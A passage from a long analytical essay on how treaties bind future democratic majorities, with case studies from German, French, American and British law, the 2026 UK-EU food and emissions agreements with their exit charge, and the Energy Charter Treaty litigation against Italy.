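The rules on override apply once a treaty is in force. Bavaria's constitutional court considered how long an agreement may bind in the first place. The case concerned gambling, which the sixteen German states regulate themselves. In 2012 they agreed on common rules that opened sports betting to private firms, with at most 20 licences. The agreement would lapse on 30 June 2021 unless at least 13 of the states' premiers voted to continue it. A single state could leave only after that. The agreement therefore bound Bavaria for nine years, a period that included state elections due in 2013 and 2018.

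Betting companies argued that this was undemocratic. Bavaria's constitutional court held in its *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 25. September 2015* that democracy does not require a right to leave an agreement during the current parliament or as soon as a new one meets. But an agreement that comprehensively regulates an important field of state law may bind for longer than Bavaria's five-year parliamentary term only in exceptional cases. The court's examples were a costly new organisation and a new regulatory model that needs a long trial.

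The court then found that the gambling agreement fell under this exception and upheld the full nine years. According to its press release, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 25. September 2015*, the states were partly opening the betting market for the first time and could do so only in stages. Hohnerlein values the ruling for linking exit to elections, so that a new parliament can at some point legislate differently. But the exception is broad, because almost any ambitious agreement sets up a new organisation or tries a new model, and a treaty on a new technology would probably do both.

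The judges were stricter about changing the rules during the nine years. The agreement let 13 premiers raise or lower the number of licences and a committee of the states issue binding guidelines on advertising. The court struck down both powers for Bavaria, because voters must be able to hold a particular state responsible for the rules that bind them. The ruling removed the easiest way to correct the agreement before it expired, but the states still agreed to drop the limit of 20 licences from January 2020.

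All the parties were German states under one federal constitution, and no court has set a general five-year limit for treaties between countries. The same reasoning could apply to such treaties, since voters have an interest in being able to change the law whether the other party is a German state or a foreign country.

### France: a promise with no way back

France abolished the death penalty in 1981. In September 2005 its president asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews treaties before ratification, about two agreements that would make abolition an international obligation. Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights bans executions in all circumstances, including war. A protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in New York in 1989, has milder terms, because a state may reserve the right to execute people for the gravest military crimes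 in wartime.

France's Constitutional Council approved Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights, the stricter of two protocols against the death penalty. A state can leave it on six months' notice once it has been a party to the Convention for five years. The Council rejected the milder New York protocol, which has no exit clause, and held that joining it would violate the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty.

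Commentators disagree about what decided the case. In his report to the French Senate, *Projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à l'interdiction de la peine de mort*, Badinter (2007), the former justice minister who had carried abolition through parliament, explained the ruling solely by the right to leave. Hohnerlein points to the Council's remark that the New York protocol would bind France "even in the event of an exceptional danger for the existence of the nation". On his reading, the Council was more worried about emergencies than permanence, so the ruling offers little guidance on democracy.

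The two readings are closer than they seem. Protocol 13 also forbids executions during an emergency, but it differs in letting a government facing one give notice of withdrawal, so it was the right to leave that met the Council's concern. An earlier ruling complicates this a little, because in 1985 the Council approved another protocol against the death penalty partly for its wartime exception and partly for its exit clause.

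The government responded by changing the constitution. In February 2007 the two houses of parliament, sitting together, voted 828 to 26 to add an article under which no one may be sentenced to death. The Assemblée nationale records that the Council's decision required the amendment. France ratified Protocol 13 that October, according to JURIST's *France ratifies European rights convention protocol to abolish death penalty* (2007), and joined the New York protocol the same month.

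The Council had in effect required a higher level of consent for a promise that France could not take back. According to Badinter, 63 per cent of the French wanted to keep the death penalty in 1981, while 38 per cent wanted to restore it in 2006. France made the commitment irrevocable only after 25 years' experience of abolition and with a large majority behind it. Later voters could repeal the new article by the same procedure, but France would still have a duty to the other parties under the New York protocol to keep the death penalty abolished.

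### A test for treaties before they bind

Hohnerlein builds a general test from these cases. He argues that a democratic constitution already limits how far one majority may commit the next, even if its text does not mention the subject. Under this limit, the present majority may still pass any law it likes, but it is restricted in which laws it may promise other countries never to change.

The first part of the test, on procedure, is that a treaty should give later majorities an adequate way to leave it or a realistic way to reform it.

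The second part of the test concerns a treaty's purpose. Some treaties serve the purposes of a constitution by protecting human rights or by stopping one state from undermining another's democratic choices, for example by helping companies escape the other state's taxes. These treaties may omit an exit clause if reform is realistic, though Hohnerlein sees a case for a right to leave as a last resort. Other treaties address problems that states cannot solve alone, such as cross-border pollution, or create something that states can only build together, such as a common market. States should be able to reconsider most of these after a time. An agreement whose only purpose is to protect a policy from future majorities fails the test.

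Hohnerlein sees problems with barring treaties on particular subjects. In 2009 the German constitutional court named fields that are especially sensitive for national democracy, including criminal law, taxation, social security, family law and schools. Banning treaties in those fields would rule out useful ones, such as guarantees of a fair trial, while leaving governments free to entrench any policy in other fields. He finds more promise in Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in the American case *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which prosecutors had used a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a microbiologist who tried to poison her neighbour. Thomas argued that the treaty power covers dealings with other nations but not purely domestic affairs. Hohnerlein would extend it to include human rights.

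An agreement between two friendly governments never to change their school curricula would probably fail Hohnerlein's test of international purpose. A tariff agreement that a government signed partly to frustrate its opponents would pass, because he treats political advantage as a side effect so long as the treaty serves some genuine international purpose. He also counts protecting wildlife within a country's own borders as such a purpose, because it is a common concern of humankind. This standard is so broad that a competent lawyer could find an international purpose for most treaties. The test would catch crude strategic entrenchment but miss the more common kind, in which a treaty has a real international aim but binds governments for much longer than that aim requires. The procedural part is therefore likely to prevent more entrenchment.

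### The objection to judicial power

The judges who apply such a test are not elected. In 2016 opponents of the trade agreement between the European Union and Canada asked the German constitutional court to stop their government from approving it. I-CONnect, a blog on comparative constitutional law, noted that the German text ran to nearly 500 pages and that an order against it would very likely have killed the agreement, with effects far beyond Germany. The article warned of a "legalisation of politics". Had the court granted the order, a handful of judges would have settled at short notice a question that divided much of Europe.

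The court refused to block the agreement but set conditions, one of which was that Germany must be able to end the agreement's provisional application by itself. I think a condition like this is a better use of judicial power than a veto, because it leaves the policy to elected politicians and protects their successors' ability to change it.

Hohnerlein wants judges to defer to governments and to step in only if a treaty has no plausible link to an international concern. Courts in many countries can review a treaty before ratification, when ministers can still renegotiate it. After ratification, a court can stop the treaty from binding parliament at home or tell the government to seek a way out, but it usually cannot release the state from its international obligations. Such deference answers much of the objection but makes the test even weaker. A government that has filled the court with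 its supporters could still use the test to escape a human rights treaty.

### When the executive controls the exit

An exit clause helps a new parliament only if someone uses it. In most countries the executive gives notice of withdrawal, and few constitutions require parliament's approval. The German judges worried about a government that refuses to leave a treaty that parliament dislikes. A government can also leave a treaty that the legislature approved. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the United Nations climate convention without asking the Senate, which had approved it in 1992.

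Some courts have limited governments' power to leave treaties on their own. South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. In February 2017 a High Court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice. A state can normally revoke its notice until the withdrawal takes effect, so a long notice period gives courts and parliaments time to act.

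The United States Congress has tried to stop future presidents from leaving NATO, the military alliance created by the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, on their own authority. Section 1250A of a defence act that Joe Biden signed in December 2023 bars a president from withdrawing from the treaty without either the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The president must also notify Congress at least 180 days beforehand, and may not spend federal money on an unauthorised withdrawal. Marco Rubio, one of the two main sponsors, became Donald Trump's secretary of state in 2025.

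The NATO law remained in force at the end of 2025. No court had ruled on it, because no president had given notice of withdrawal. Its validity is uncertain. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive, concluded that another law intruded on the president's exclusive authority over treaties and diplomacy by requiring 120 days' warning before the president left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. The same reasoning would count against the NATO law.

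The Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress's consent. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the court dismissed the case. Four justices considered the dispute a political question that courts should not decide. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress had not yet confronted the president. Section 1250A is such a confrontation, so a ruling is more likely if a president defies it, though someone with standing would still have to sue.

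Even a valid statute restricting the president's power to withdraw might not keep the United States in NATO. Other states can normally rely on a head of state's notice of withdrawal, whatever domestic law requires. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so Congress or the courts would have that year to force the president to revoke it.

The statute constrains democracy much less than a lock-in would. The treaty itself once bound voters, because no member could leave during its first twenty years, which included five American presidential elections. Section 1250A binds only the president. It gives the allies no new rights, and Congress can repeal it like any other law. In 2025 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to take the country out of NATO. Apart from the Senate's own rules on ending debate, enacting it would require only a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Voters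 who want to leave can still make that decision by electing a president and a Congress that support it, though they may have to wait an election or two because only a third of the Senate is elected every two years.

The statute also limits a president's power to leave the treaty more than it limits how the president carries it out. The treaty requires each ally to respond to an attack on another with such action "as it deems necessary", so a president could keep the United States in the alliance and do very little. Congress has begun to address this separately, and in December 2025 it restricted cuts that would keep American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days.

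## Britain and the European Union as a case history

Between 1973 and 2026, Britain joined the European institutions, left them, and then agreed to follow some of their rules again. Its governments made or considered commitments that ranged from fairly easy to almost impossible to leave. If binding later voters provokes backlash, there should be some evidence of it in Britain's record, although one country's history is not enough to establish a cause.

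### From one referendum to the next

Britain joined the European Economic Community in January 1973 under the Treaty of Rome, which had no end date and no exit clause. Edward Heath's government took the country in without a referendum, and its bill passed second reading in the Commons by eight votes. Harold Wilson's Labour government renegotiated some of the terms and held a referendum in June 1975, in which 67 per cent of those voting chose to stay. Wilson's ministers treated the vote as decisive, so Britain could in practice have left decades before any treaty set out a procedure for leaving.

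In its leaflet for the 1975 referendum, the government told voters that Parliament could still repeal the act that had taken Britain into the European Community, and that a British minister could veto any new law or tax that harmed the national interest. The veto promise lost much of its value as later treaties let governments outvote one another on more subjects. The Single European Act of 1986 did this for most single market rules. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union (EU), and the treaties of Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon extended its powers. Parliament approved all five by statute, and no British government held a referendum on any of them.

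Britain's handling of the Lisbon Treaty caused particular resentment, and many Eurosceptics considered the treaty an imposition. Labour's 2005 manifesto had promised a referendum on a proposed European constitution. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution that year, and EU governments moved much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty. Gordon Brown's government argued that this was a different document and ratified it in 2008 without a referendum. But the treaty also gave Britain its first explicit right to leave the EU. Under Article 50, any member can leave on two years' notice, even if the two sides agree no terms.

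### The European Union Act 2011

The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in 2010 tried to bind later governments through the European Union Act 2011, which required both a statute and a national referendum before a government could agree to a treaty change that moved powers from Britain to the EU. The same rule covered some decisions that needed no new treaty, such as adopting the euro or giving up border controls. The act exempted treaties that admitted new members and changes that applied only to other countries. In 2012, for example, Parliament approved a treaty change for the eurozone's rescue fund without a referendum.

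The coalition had already promised to transfer no powers during its own term, so the act mattered mainly for its successors. It required a referendum to give the EU more power but not to take power back. The act was only weakly entrenched, because no parliament can bind the next and a simple majority could have repealed it at any time. But a government that repealed it would have had to explain why it did not want to ask the voters.

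No government tested that pressure, because none proposed a change that required a referendum before Parliament repealed the act in 2018, as Britain prepared to leave. The act also failed to satisfy the EU's opponents, who objected to the powers the EU already had, because it gave voters a say only over future transfers. Three months after it became law, about 80 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for a referendum on membership, and David Cameron promised one in January 2013.

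### Sovereignty and the vote to leave

In June 2016, 52 per cent of voters chose to leave the EU. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions opinion research, surveyed 12,369 people who had voted about the main reason for their choice. Among Leave voters, 49 per cent chose the principle that Britain should take its own decisions, and a third chose control over immigration and borders. Another 13 per cent chose the reason closest to an objection to being bound, that remaining would leave Britain with little choice about how the EU expanded its membership or powers.

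These answers are good evidence that the commitment itself provoked opposition, but they do not fully separate that opposition from concern about immigration. Many people wanted Britain to control its laws so that it could admit fewer migrants. When researchers at the Centre for Social Investigation in Oxford asked Leave voters to rank four reasons, control of immigration came ahead of the EU's role in law-making.

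The voters' ages also fit poorly with an explanation based on consent. By 2016 nobody under 59 had had a vote on membership. If people resented a commitment because they had never agreed to it, the young should have been keenest to leave. In Ashcroft's survey, 73 per cent of voters aged 18 to 24 chose Remain, while 60 per cent of those aged 65 and over, who had been old enough to vote in 1975, chose Leave. Age is correlated with many other differences, so this does not refute the consent explanation, but it suggests that Leave voters were angrier about what membership had become than about having inherited it. Older Eurosceptics often said that they had voted for a common market and found themselves in a political union.

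Other causes also contributed to Brexit. Net migration reached about 330,000 in 2015, several newspapers had campaigned against the EU for years, and Nigel Farage's UK Independence Party was taking votes from the Conservatives. Twenty-seven other countries had accepted the same treaties, mostly without referendums on each, and none of them left. Cross-country studies of how Brexit affected voters elsewhere don't address what caused it.

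Britain's record as a member shows that a right to leave is not enough to prevent backlash, and that opponents of a treaty can use such a right to get their way without breaking the law. Because Britain could lawfully leave throughout its membership, its record cannot show how voters react when there is no lawful exit.

### The backstop

Leaving the EU threatened to bring back checks on the border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, which the British and Irish governments wanted to keep open to protect the peace settlement of 1998. Theresa May's withdrawal agreement of November 2018 therefore included a "backstop". If Britain and the EU found no better solution by the end of a transition period, the whole United Kingdom would stay in a customs territory with the EU, and Northern Ireland would also follow many single-market rules. The arrangement would last until both sides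 agreed to replace it, so Britain could not end it unilaterally.

The Attorney General, Geoffrey Cox, advised the cabinet that the backstop would "endure indefinitely" until a new agreement replaced it, even if talks had plainly broken down. Ministers published the advice in December 2018, after the Commons had found them in contempt of Parliament for withholding it. The following March the EU offered further assurances, which Cox thought reduced the risk of the EU trapping Britain by negotiating in bad faith. But he advised that if the two sides simply could not agree, Britain would still have "no internationally lawful means" of leaving the backstop without the EU's consent. The backstop would have been harder to leave than the EU, which a member state can leave without the others' consent.

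The Commons rejected the agreement three times.

| Date | For | Against | Margin of defeat | Conservative MPs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2019 | 202 | 432 | 230 | 118 |
| 12 March 2019 | 242 | 391 | 149 | 75 |
| 29 March 2019 | 286 | 344 | 58 | 34 |

The best evidence that the backstop was to blame is a vote on 29 January, when MPs decided by 317 to 301 that they would support the agreement if "alternative arrangements" replaced the backstop. Two weeks earlier the Commons had rejected the agreement by 230 votes. But the amendment MPs passed did not specify an alternative that the EU was likely to accept, so they could support it without committing themselves to a workable replacement. Most Labour MPs opposed the agreement for other reasons, and some wanted a second referendum.

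The third vote also shows that some opponents of the backstop were willing to accept it. Boris Johnson, who had resigned from May's cabinet over Brexit and attacked the backstop for months, voted for the agreement on 29 March with the backstop still in it. So did many colleagues who feared that Brexit might otherwise not happen. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), whose ten MPs kept May in office, voted against the agreement each time.

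The EU had a serious reason to refuse an end date for the backstop. A guarantee against border checks does little for people who live near the border if it expires as soon as talks fail. The backstop therefore gave the EU the reassurance that can justify binding later governments, but no later British government could have lawfully left it without the EU's consent. MPs never approved the backstop, so it never bound a later government. The opposition to it came before ratification, when Parliament could still prevent the commitment.

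### A commitment that voters have to renew

Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and replaced the backstop with an arrangement that left Great Britain outside the EU's customs rules. Northern Ireland alone would apply those rules and many of the EU's standards for goods, and its Assembly would vote periodically on whether to continue. The main trade articles continue for four more years if a simple majority approves, or eight if the vote has cross-community support, meaning substantial backing from both unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. If the Assembly refuses, the articles lapse two years later.

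Ending the backstop would have required the EU's agreement, whereas the new arrangement needs majority support to continue. It won that support on 10 December 2024, by 48 votes to 36. No unionist voted in favour, so the approval lasts four years and the next decision is due by the end of 2028.

A recurring vote did not prevent backlash either. The DUP walked out of Northern Ireland's government in February 2022, in protest at barriers to trade with Great Britain, and stayed out for two years. Unionists expected to lose the consent vote when it came. They also objected that Assembly members could not demand cross-community support in that vote, as a large enough group normally can for a controversial measure. Kelsen's condition for majority rule was that the minority have a chance of becoming the majority, and a periodic vote offers less to a minority that sees little chance of doing so. Even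 so, opponents of the arrangement can try to win the seats they need to vote it down at the Assembly election due in 2027, an option they would not have had under the backstop.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Andy Burnham's Labour government and the EU announced three agreements. One sets common standards for food and farm products, so that most border checks on them can end. Another links the two sides' emissions trading schemes, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon dioxide. The third is a youth experience scheme. In *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations*, Peers (2026) observes that the new treaties bring back alignment with EU law, contributions to the EU budget and a possible role for the EU's court, all of which the previous government had negotiated away.

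The core of the food agreement is a requirement that Britain apply the EU's rules and keep up with them as they change, which negotiators call dynamic alignment. The draft text, published as the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, covers animal and plant health, pesticides, organic produce, food labelling and much else. Fella (2026), in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, explains that Britain can comment on new EU rules while officials draft them but cannot vote on them. If Britain declines to adopt a new rule, the EU may respond with "appropriate temporary measures". Independent arbitrators settle disputes, and the EU's court interprets any questions of EU law.

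Either side can end the food agreement by giving notice. But a side that does so in the first ten years of its operation has to pay the other's costs of re-establishing the border checks and infrastructure that the agreement made unnecessary. If a side leaves because the other has committed a serious and continuous breach, and the arbitrators confirm this, the side in breach pays instead. A later British government could not avoid paying by staying in and ignoring the rules, because the EU could then obtain a ruling, end the agreement itself and recover its costs from Britain.

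Early press reports said the ten-year clause also applied to the emissions agreement. Fella describes a charge only for the food agreement, although either side can leave the emissions agreement by giving notice too. The difference makes sense, since linking two carbon markets does not involve dismantling border posts. The Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) estimates that the link will exempt about £6.5 billion of British exports from new EU carbon taxes. Those exports would lose the exemption if Britain left the emissions agreement.

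The agreements are also tied to one another. None takes effect until both sides have ratified all three. If a government cancels either the food agreement or the youth scheme, both end, so a government that objected only to the youth scheme would lose the food agreement too. It might also owe the exit charge, if cancelling the youth scheme counts as cancelling the food agreement. The food and emissions agreements would normally lapse if either side ended the main trade agreement of 2020. These links narrow a successor's choices more than the charge does, because they prevent it from keeping the parts its voters like.

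The Cabinet Office expects the emissions link to start on 1 January 2028 and the food agreement on 1 March. On that timetable, the charge would apply until early 2038. Britain must hold a general election by the summer of 2029 and another within five years after that, so at least two newly elected parliaments will inherit the charge.

### The argument over the charge

The idea became public in January 2026, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister and detailed talks had not begun. Cooke's *EU ‘demands Farage clause’ in Brexit reset talks with Starmer* quotes an EU diplomat who called the clause a "safety provision to provide stability and a deterrent for Farage and co". The diplomat said the EU wanted an agreement that would last beyond the next British election. British officials answered that such terms were standard and would apply to both sides.

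The official reply was only partly right. Nearly all trade agreements set out how a signatory may leave, but few require it to pay. The main British–EU trade agreement requires only twelve months' notice. The duty to pay applies to both sides, so the EU would owe Britain money if it left first. But two major British parties with a prospect of power promise to end the agreement, and the EU has no such party. The duty therefore mainly affects the opposition in Britain.

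Herbert (2026), in *Right-wingers fume at 'Farage penalty' in UK-EU deal*, reports that Farage, who now leads Reform UK, called the plan "wholly illegitimate" and said he would renege on the deal as prime minister. His deputy, Richard Tice, said a Reform government would refuse to pay. The Conservatives have promised to repeal the legislation and scrap the deal. Self (2026), in *Nigel Farage brands Burnham’s EU bill a ‘democratic outrage’*, reports that their leader, Kemi Badenoch, told the Commons the deal would subject Britain to EU law and European courts "in perpetuity". She is wrong about the treaty, because Britain can lawfully leave it by giving notice, though reneging on it would be unlawful.

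Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank that favours closer cooperation, also criticised the charge. In *Labour losses rattle EU reset* (May 2026), he warned that the clause would cloud a fresh start and would probably achieve nothing, because Farage would refuse to pay. He also thought it would give Reform a line of attack. Bond wanted the EU to drop the clause if it hoped that future British governments would see alignment "as being in their own interest".

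Britain's history suggests that a refusal is not certain. In July 2017 Johnson, then foreign secretary, told the Commons that the EU could "go whistle" for the large sums it wanted from Britain on departure. As prime minister he signed a withdrawal agreement that committed Britain to a settlement of about £30 billion. But Johnson wanted an orderly exit and a trade agreement in return. A Reform government that wanted little from the EU would have less reason to pay. Fella notes, however, that if one side ignores an arbitration ruling, the other may suspend parts of the main trade agreement as well. Refusing to pay for border posts could therefore lead to tariffs on unrelated exports.

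### Is the opposition about the charge?

The Commons gave the implementing bill a second reading on 7 December 2026 by 397 votes to 116. In the arguments on both sides reported by James, Meakin-Durrant and Taylor (2026) in *MPs back Andy Burnham’s new EU deal*, MPs talked mostly about alignment, and the exit charge was a minor theme. The former Conservative cabinet minister Julian Smith, who had voted Remain, said alignment would leave the Commons unable to stop new rules or debate them properly. His colleague Iain Duncan Smith objected that ministers could make large changes by regulation. One Labour MP, Emma Lewell, abstained over concerns about sovereignty, according to Self (2026) in *Labour MP Emma Lewell rebels against EU bill over ‘sovereignty’ fears*. Outside Parliament, agricultural advisers warned in FarmingUK's *UK-EU food deal risks putting British farming in a regulatory 'straitjacket'*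 (2026) that farmers would have no vote on future changes.

The timing also supports this conclusion. Reform and the Conservatives had promised to overturn dynamic alignment before anyone reported the draft clause, so the charge cannot have caused their opposition. It did give opponents a memorable grievance, and newspapers soon named it the "Farage penalty".

The complaint about alignment resembles the one that grew between 1975 and 2016, since voters would again accept an arrangement once and then receive a stream of rules made elsewhere. It is stronger now in one respect, because Britain had ministers and elected representatives who voted on new laws when it was an EU member, and under the food agreement it will have neither. But the agreement covers far less than EU membership did, and Parliament can refuse a rule if it is willing to face the EU's response. Hamish Falconer, the minister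 responsible, called alignment a "sovereign decision". That is a fair description of the decision to sign, but it is a less convincing answer to people who will dislike a rule adopted in 2033.

Opponents also dispute whether the government has a mandate. Farage told the Commons that Labour had won the 2024 election on a promise not to rejoin the single market and was now joining "a chunk of it". Yet the manifesto also promised an agreement on food standards, as Peers points out, so voters had been told about the subject, though not the terms. *Conservatives move to block Burnham’s EU bill in commons vote* (Self, 2026) reports that Burnham cites polling in which nearly three-quarters of people want a closer relationship with Europe. But people who want this may not approve of automatic alignment or a charge for leaving. MPs had eleven days between the publication of the food and emissions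 texts and the vote on second reading, a short time to consider a commitment that could outlast two parliaments.

The Conservatives' amendment to block the bill also raised the issue of carbon pricing. They argue that the emissions agreement would prevent a future government from scrapping the carbon tax. That may well be true while the agreement lasts. But a government elected on a promise to scrap the tax could give notice, leave the agreement without an exit charge, and then abolish the tax. It would have to accept the EU's carbon taxes on British exports, but the EU could impose those even if Britain had never signed the agreement.

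### Recovering costs or penalising exit

The terms of the food agreement look more like compensation than punishment. Britain would owe the cost of restoring checks that the EU had given up in reliance on the agreement, not a fixed penalty. A January draft, described in The Irish Times' *EU seeking ‘Farage clause’ in Brexit ‘reset’ agreement with UK*, listed infrastructure, equipment, initial recruitment and training. It did not list the trade that European companies would lose or inspectors' wages in later years.

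Suppose that rebuilding the EU's border posts costs £500 million and that the EU saves £60 million a year while they are closed. If Britain leaves after eight years, it owes the full £500 million. The EU has already saved £480 million by then, so it is only £20 million worse off than if it had never signed, and the charge looks excessive. But if Britain stayed, the EU would have no posts to rebuild and would go on saving £60 million a year, so the charge covers only part of the harm that leaving does. This second comparison is the relevant one if the aim is to make a successor government take account of the harm its decision causes.

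The ten-year limit also favours a government that leaves late, because the charge falls to nothing in the eleventh year even though posts will cost as much to rebuild then as in the tenth. A government that left soon after the 2029 election might owe relatively little, because some facilities would probably still be standing.

Whether the charge stays compensatory depends on who checks the bill. The EU would have little reason to rebuild cheaply at Britain's expense, and it could be tempted to replace old posts with better ones. A successor government also cannot know the exact sum before it leaves, and that uncertainty could deter it even if the final bill were fair. An independent audit and a published ceiling would mostly solve these problems and make it harder for opponents to call the charge a fine.

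The Irish Times suggests that the exit charge could cost billions of pounds. The closest comparison is the €5.4 billion reserve that the EU set up to help its members cope with Brexit. Ireland's share was €920 million. France spent at least €200 million on customs officers, border police and inspectors at its Channel ports and the tunnel, and the Netherlands hired more than 900 customs officials. The exit charge should be much smaller than the reserve, which covered every kind of disruption from Brexit, because food checks are only one part of that disruption.

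Even a charge as large as the whole reserve might not be a new government's main reason to stay. The Cabinet Office projects that the food agreement will add up to £5.1 billion a year to the British economy by 2040. If that is right, leaving would cost Britain about as much in a single year as the reserve, and the lost trade would deter a new government far more than the charge. If the estimate is much too high, as the agreement's opponents believe, a new government might gain from leaving even after paying in full. Either way, the new government would still decide whether to leave, even with the charge.

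Northern Ireland complicates that decision. Its businesses already follow much of the EU's food law under the arrangement that the Assembly renewed in 2024. In *Mapping the Windsor Framework and UK-EU Reset*, a paper for the Assembly, Doherty (2026) finds that about 18 of the 47 groups of EU law that the arrangement lists for trade in goods concern food, animal and plant health. From 2028 Great Britain would follow similar rules, which should ease the movement of food across the Irish Sea. A British government that left the treaty would probably bring some of those barriers back, and unionists would be among the first to complain. Although no clause in the treaty mentions it, this would make leaving harder for any party that describes itself as a defender of the union.

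The diplomat's remark about deterring "Farage and co" is still evidence of strategic entrenchment, since it names the politicians the clause is meant to discourage. But it came from one unnamed diplomat on the EU's side, who also spoke of stability. The EU would have wanted its costs covered whichever British party threatened to leave. The terms match those costs well enough that a later British government would have weak grounds for refusing to pay, even if it had good grounds for leaving.

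No successor government has yet faced the choice. The texts await legal checks and signature, and the food agreement will not operate before 2028. If a government elected in 2029 keeps it, nobody will be able to say with confidence whether it did so because of the charge, the trade or a change of mind. A government that left and paid would show more clearly that voters had kept the power to reverse the decision and that the EU had recovered its costs. If a government left and refused to pay, Bond's prediction would have come true, and the EU would have to decide whether recovering the cost of border posts was worth a trade dispute.

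## Trade, investment and drug treaties as case histories

Treaties on energy, trade and drugs differ widely in how hard they are to leave, so comparing them is a rough way to check whether treaties that are harder to leave face more opposition. An oil company has already sued Italy under a treaty that Italy had left, while no British government has yet received a bill for leaving the food agreement.

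### Investors who can sue a government

European governments proposed the Energy Charter Treaty in the early 1990s, largely to protect companies that invested in the oil and gas fields of the former Soviet Union. Its members promise foreign investors fair treatment and compensation for expropriation. An investor who believes a government has broken these promises can take it to arbitration under Article 26 without help from the investor's own government. Each side normally names one arbitrator, and a third presides. The arbitrators can order the state to pay, but they do not repeal laws. The investor can ask courts in other countries to enforce the award against the state's property.

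A new majority can therefore change its energy policy, but it may have to pay for doing so. The Swedish company Vattenfall sued Germany under the treaty over the 2011 decision to close all nuclear power stations, and Germany agreed in 2021 to pay it about €1.4 billion. Germany's constitutional court had also ruled in 2016 that the owners deserved some compensation, so the treaty was not the only reason for the payment.

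Critics fear that governments will drop good policies to avoid such claims, though this is hard to prove because a law that nobody proposes leaves little trace. In a rare visible case, New Zealand delayed its law on plain cigarette packets while the tobacco company Philip Morris pursued a claim against Australia under Australia's investment treaty with Hong Kong, and passed the law after Australia won.

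By December 2023 investors had brought 162 cases under the Energy Charter Treaty, according to Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026), a note by a firm that acts for both investors and states. In about 70 per cent of them, an investor from one EU country was suing another EU country. Climate campaigners objected that the treaty protected coal, oil and gas, but it also protected solar power. Spain had guaranteed solar companies a fixed price and then cut it drastically. In one case the arbitrators accepted that Spain could change its law but held that the companies could not have expected such a sharp cut. A government that wants private money for a long energy transition has some reason to make promises that would be expensive for its successors to break.

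### Italy's drilling ban

Italy gave notice at the end of 2014 that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, officially to save on membership fees, and its exit took effect on 1 January 2016. The treaty's twenty-year survival clause protects investments made in Italy before that date until 2036, a period in which Italians will have elected at least four parliaments.

The best-known claim arose from a policy change just before the exit. *Decision on Annulment* (2025), from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, sets out the history. In 2010 Italy banned oil and gas drilling within 12 miles of its coast. In 2012 Mario Monti's government exempted companies that had already applied to produce, partly to avoid lawsuits, and in return raised the royalty on offshore oil from 4 to 7 per cent and on gas from 7 to 10 per cent. In August 2014 the British company Rockhopper bought the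 firms that held a permit for the Ombrina Mare field, off Abruzzo, for about €36 million.

Ten regional councils then demanded referendums on drilling. Parliament prevented most of them by withdrawing the exception in late 2015. On 29 January 2016, four weeks after Italy had left the treaty, the ministry refused Rockhopper's application. A referendum on how long existing platforms could operate still went ahead that April, but it failed because fewer than a third of voters took part.

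In August 2022 the arbitrators awarded Rockhopper €190.7 million plus interest, more than five times what it had paid. They reasoned that the environment ministry's earlier approval had given the company a right to a production licence, and that refusing the licence expropriated that right. They insisted that they were deciding only whether Italy owed compensation, not taking a side on the environment. The ban stayed in force, but a government that expects to pay five times an investor's outlay will think harder about a ban than one that expects only to refund it.

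Rockhopper had a fair grievance, because it had bought the permit while the exception was law. The amount it was awarded is harder to defend. The purchase price is some evidence of what the permit was worth with the exception in place, and the price of oil had more than halved by the time of the refusal. Italy's appointed arbitrator wrote in a separate opinion that the purchase price was low because other companies had already given up on the project. He agreed that there had been an expropriation, but would have rejected the company's other main claim, that Italy had treated it unfairly.

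A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because the arbitrator Rockhopper appointed had not disclosed that Italy once prosecuted him over his work as a lawyer. Italy's highest court had annulled his convictions because the time limit had run out. The committee expressed no view on whether the award was right. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that Rockhopper has since brought a new claim and will collect €31 million from insurance against annulment. A decade after Italy left the treaty, its taxpayers still do not know what the drilling ban will cost them.

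### Leaving, and cancelling what remains

The members began discussing a reform of the treaty in 2017 and adopted one only in December 2024, by which time many had lost patience. IISD's *New Agreement Marks First Step in Addressing Energy Charter Treaty Legacy* reports that the governments that left generally said the proposed reform would not let them decarbonise as fast as the Paris Agreement required. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the exits of France, Germany and Poland took effect in December 2023, and those of Luxembourg, Slovenia, Portugal and Spain over the following sixteen months. Britain's exit took effect on 27 April 2025. A Conservative government had given notice, and its Labour successor could have revoked it but let it stand. The EU itself left two months later, and existing investments keep their protection against it until June 2045, as Cuatrecasas' *The EU and Euratom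 withdraw from the Energy Charter Treaty* explains.

The survival clause did not stop these governments from leaving, and it may have led them to leave sooner. The clause's twenty years begin only when a state has left, so a government that expects to leave eventually has a reason to leave immediately, before anyone makes new investments that the clause would cover.

A state that wants to stop protecting fossil-fuel investments could do so sooner by staying in the treaty than by leaving, although it would go on protecting other kinds of energy investment. Under the reform, fossil-fuel investments made in the EU before September 2025 lose their protection by the end of 2040 at the latest, provided the new terms take effect for the country concerned. Germany, which left in 2023, must protect such investments until the end of 2043 under the old text.

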